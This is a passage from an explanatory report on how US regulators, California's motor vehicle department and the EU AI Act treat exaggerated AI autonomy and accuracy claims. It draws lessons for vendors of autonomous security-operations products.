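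*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) supported the complaint and the whole order, though Ferguson considered the right to cancel to be at "the very edge" of the FTC's authority. He reasoned that Evolv was still breaking the law if it held schools to contracts it had won by deception, so a court could order it to stop. He rejected Holyoak's description of the remedy because true rescission would also return the schools' money, putting them back where they were before they signed.

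Ferguson also accepted that the FTC could not demand those refunds in this kind of case. He agreed with the Supreme Court's unanimous 2021 ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the section covers future conduct and does not allow the FTC to recover money for past violations. His opinion carries more weight now that he has become the FTC's chairman.

### AI cases from IntelliVision to Cox Media

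In December 2024 the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software for home security systems. IntelliVision had claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had no racial or gender bias, and couldn't be fooled by a photo or video. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for all three claims. IntelliVision had also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the complaint, it used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images.

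Altered copies of a picture make a sample look larger without adding much information. Twenty altered pictures of each person would give IntelliVision two million images of the same 100,000 people. The FTC's final order requires IntelliVision to have competent and reliable testing before it makes claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to fake images.

Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate, but in April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had measured 53% on general-purpose content. According to the complaint, the model was good mainly at classifying academic writing. A security product can have the same weakness if its vendor measures accuracy on one kind of network and sells the product to customers with another. The FTC's final order required Workado to stop advertising accuracy that it couldn't support with competent and reliable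 evidence.

The FTC also challenged DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could substitute for a human lawyer. It alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's output was as good as a lawyer's. By the same reasoning, a vendor that claims its product can replace Tier 1 analysts should have compared the two on the same alerts.

The case closest to autonomy claims about security products involved telephone sales. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), Air AI advertised an AI agent that could "autonomously take actions" in more than 5,000 applications and "requires zero management". The FTC alleged that the agent often failed at basic tasks, such as placing calls and booking appointments, and that customers had to write an answer in advance for every question a caller might ask. It also alleged that one customer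 spent months building an agent for a construction company, then found that it invented answers to questions he hadn't covered.

If these allegations are right, Air AI misstated how much human work its product needed, which is autonomy-washing. But the case also relied heavily on promises about earnings and refunds. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks to Ban Air AI From Marketing Business Opportunities* lists product performance as one of several subjects on which Air AI allegedly misled customers. The FTC therefore didn't have to define "autonomous" or decide how much human help would make that description false.

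The FTC continued to bring and settle AI cases in 2026. It resolved a case against Growth Cave in January, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026). In May it announced actions against Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms. The FTC alleged that the firms told small businesses that an AI tool listened to conversations through smart devices and used them to target advertisements, but that they had no such tool and were reselling email lists at a large markup. The FTC (2026) finalized the orders in August, and the three firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total.

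In that case, the FTC accused the two smaller firms of supplying Cox with marketing material that misled Cox's customers. This matters to companies that sell security services built on someone else's AI agent. If the maker of a SOC agent gives resellers a brochure with a false claim of autonomy, it could be liable for misleading the resellers' customers, even if it never sold them anything directly.

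### The reopened Rytr order

The FTC also set aside a 2024 order on 22 December 2025 that had banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, from offering a service that generates customer reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the FTC's first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which told it to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

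The FTC's reasons for setting aside its order against Rytr do little to protect vendors that exaggerate. The FTC had argued that customers might use Rytr's tool to write fake reviews, not that Rytr had lied about its product. It didn't allege that anyone had published such a review. The *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that this did not amount to a violation. It added that the FTC would continue to pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cited DoNotPay as an example.

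A bigger weakness in the FTC's enforcement is its difficulty recovering money. If Cox had not settled, the FTC would have had to win an administrative order and then go to federal court to seek payment, DLA Piper notes. Air AI's settlement, announced in 2026, included an $18 million judgment, but its operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford more, CFO Dive reported. The FTC had estimated customers' losses at about $19 million, so the payment is roughly a quarter of a cent for each dollar lost.

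An FTC order makes later violations more expensive. When the FTC announced the IntelliVision case, the maximum civil penalty for breaking an administrative order was $51,744 per violation. A vendor that has never been under an order has less to fear, and it might earn several million dollars from a false claim before the FTC notices.

### Misleading investors

Vendors make many of the same claims to investors as they make to customers, and a false claim to an investor can break securities law even if no customer complains. The main questions are whether the statement was false or misleading and whether a reasonable investor would have considered it important. The law covers a start-up's pitch to venture capital firms as well as a listed company's reports. A security start-up that raises $100 million by claiming its agents work alone takes a legal risk if its staff secretly do much of the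 work.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has brought at least two cases about hidden human labour. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, which sold an AI system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC, Presto claimed that the product removed the need for people to take orders, but people had to help with the great majority of them. Presto had also presented another company's technology as its own for a time. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and financial condition.

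In the second case, from April 2025, the SEC sued Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, and federal prosecutors in New York charged him with fraud. Nate's shopping app was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website. The SEC and prosecutors alleged that Saniger raised more than $40 million while telling investors that the app completed over 90% of purchases automatically. According to prosecutors, the true rate was effectively zero because contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing the purchases by hand.

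Both cases depended on something the company could count:

automation rate = jobs finished without a person ÷ all jobs

A SOC vendor could calculate the same figure for verdicts. If its staff review 300 of every 1,000 verdicts before customers see them, its automation rate is at most 70%, however well the software would have done without review. The vendor has the records, so it would struggle to defend a false figure as an honest mistake.

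Investors can also sue without waiting for a regulator. In *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2024), Gerald Raby sued Evolv and several individuals on behalf of Evolv's investors, about eight months before the FTC's settlement. Any money from such a suit goes to investors, not to customers who bought the product because of the same claim, though the court documents may help those customers negotiate refunds.

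### California's ruling on "Autopilot"

The clearest legal ruling on a name that suggests autonomy concerns Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. The insurance institute's survey found that this name raised drivers' expectations. In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability".

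Tesla answered that it had always told customers to supervise the car. An administrative law judge heard the case in 2025 and concluded that both names were misleading despite those warnings. The department adopted that conclusion in December 2025. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days, but the department put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing.

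Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, so neither licence would be suspended. Tesla sued the same month to overturn the ruling.

This decision carries more weight on the facts than the FTC's settlements because a judge heard evidence from both sides. But it has limited force outside California's car market, because the department applied state rules for car makers and dealers, and security vendors have no comparable licence to lose. Since 2023, a California law has also prohibited naming or describing a driver-assistance feature in a way that suggests the car can drive itself. No similar law appears to exist for security software.

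The reasoning in Tesla's case is easier to apply to security vendors. A vendor might sell an "autonomous SOC" and explain in its documentation that customers must review every verdict. Tesla made much the same defence, and it failed. A vendor would be safer if it stated the need for review beside the product's name, so that buyers would see both at once.

### The EU AI Act and cybersecurity

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight directly, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the maker of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Other articles require the maker to state the system's accuracy in its instructions and the customer to assign competent people to oversee it.

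AI SOC products generally fall outside these duties. The closest use on the Act's high-risk list is AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water or major digital networks. Under Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components, so a security product that isolates a power company's computers would probably not qualify. Recitals are not binding, though courts use them to interpret the articles.

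The word "solely" leaves the status of some products unclear. An agent that blocks intruders at a waterworks is outside the category, but one that also shuts down pumps when the pressure becomes dangerous probably isn't. Products that monitor employees may also be covered, because the Act's list includes AI that evaluates workers' behaviour and performance. A product that judges whether an attacker has taken over a payroll clerk's account is doing cybersecurity, but it may well be high-risk if it also gives her manager a monthly score for how trustworthy she is.

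The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. The delay makes little difference to most SOC vendors, since the duties wouldn't have covered them.

Other EU laws do cover these products. The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of software, including security software, to design it securely and fix its vulnerabilities, with most duties applying from December 2027. It does not address how many attacks a security product misses. EU countries must also have laws that protect businesses from misleading advertising, but each country decides how to enforce them. A European buyer who wants the oversight features in Article 14 will usually have to ask for them in the contract.

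### Cases against security companies

Regulators have punished security companies for deception about things other than how well their products detect attacks. In 2024 the FTC required the antivirus company Avast to pay $16.5 million over allegations that it had sold customers' browsing data after promising to protect them from online tracking. The same year, the SEC fined Check Point and Mimecast just under $1 million each for playing down breaches of their own systems.

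In 2010 LifeLock, which sold protection against identity theft, paid $12 million to settle charges by the FTC and 35 states that it had falsely promised to prevent identity theft. In 2015 it agreed to pay $100 million for allegedly violating that settlement. Among other things, the FTC alleged that LifeLock had falsely advertised that it would alert customers as soon as it saw a sign of trouble. That claim was about how a security service performed, but not about whether it worked without people.

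An agency may be investigating even though no case is public. The FTC said in its 1984 statement that it asks individual companies for their evidence in private and rarely makes such an investigation public before it ends, so it may already have asked a SOC vendor for its test results.

A SOC product's failures are also less likely to reach a regulator than Evolv's were. After the stabbing, the school knew that the scanner had missed a knife, but a company may never connect a theft to an alert that the product closed. Companies that do may prefer not to publicize the breach.

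When it investigates a vendor, the FTC can legally demand internal documents that buyers can't see, including test results and any records of how often staff reviewed or changed the product's verdicts. It could use those records to check a claim that the product works without supervision, without counting the attacks the product missed.
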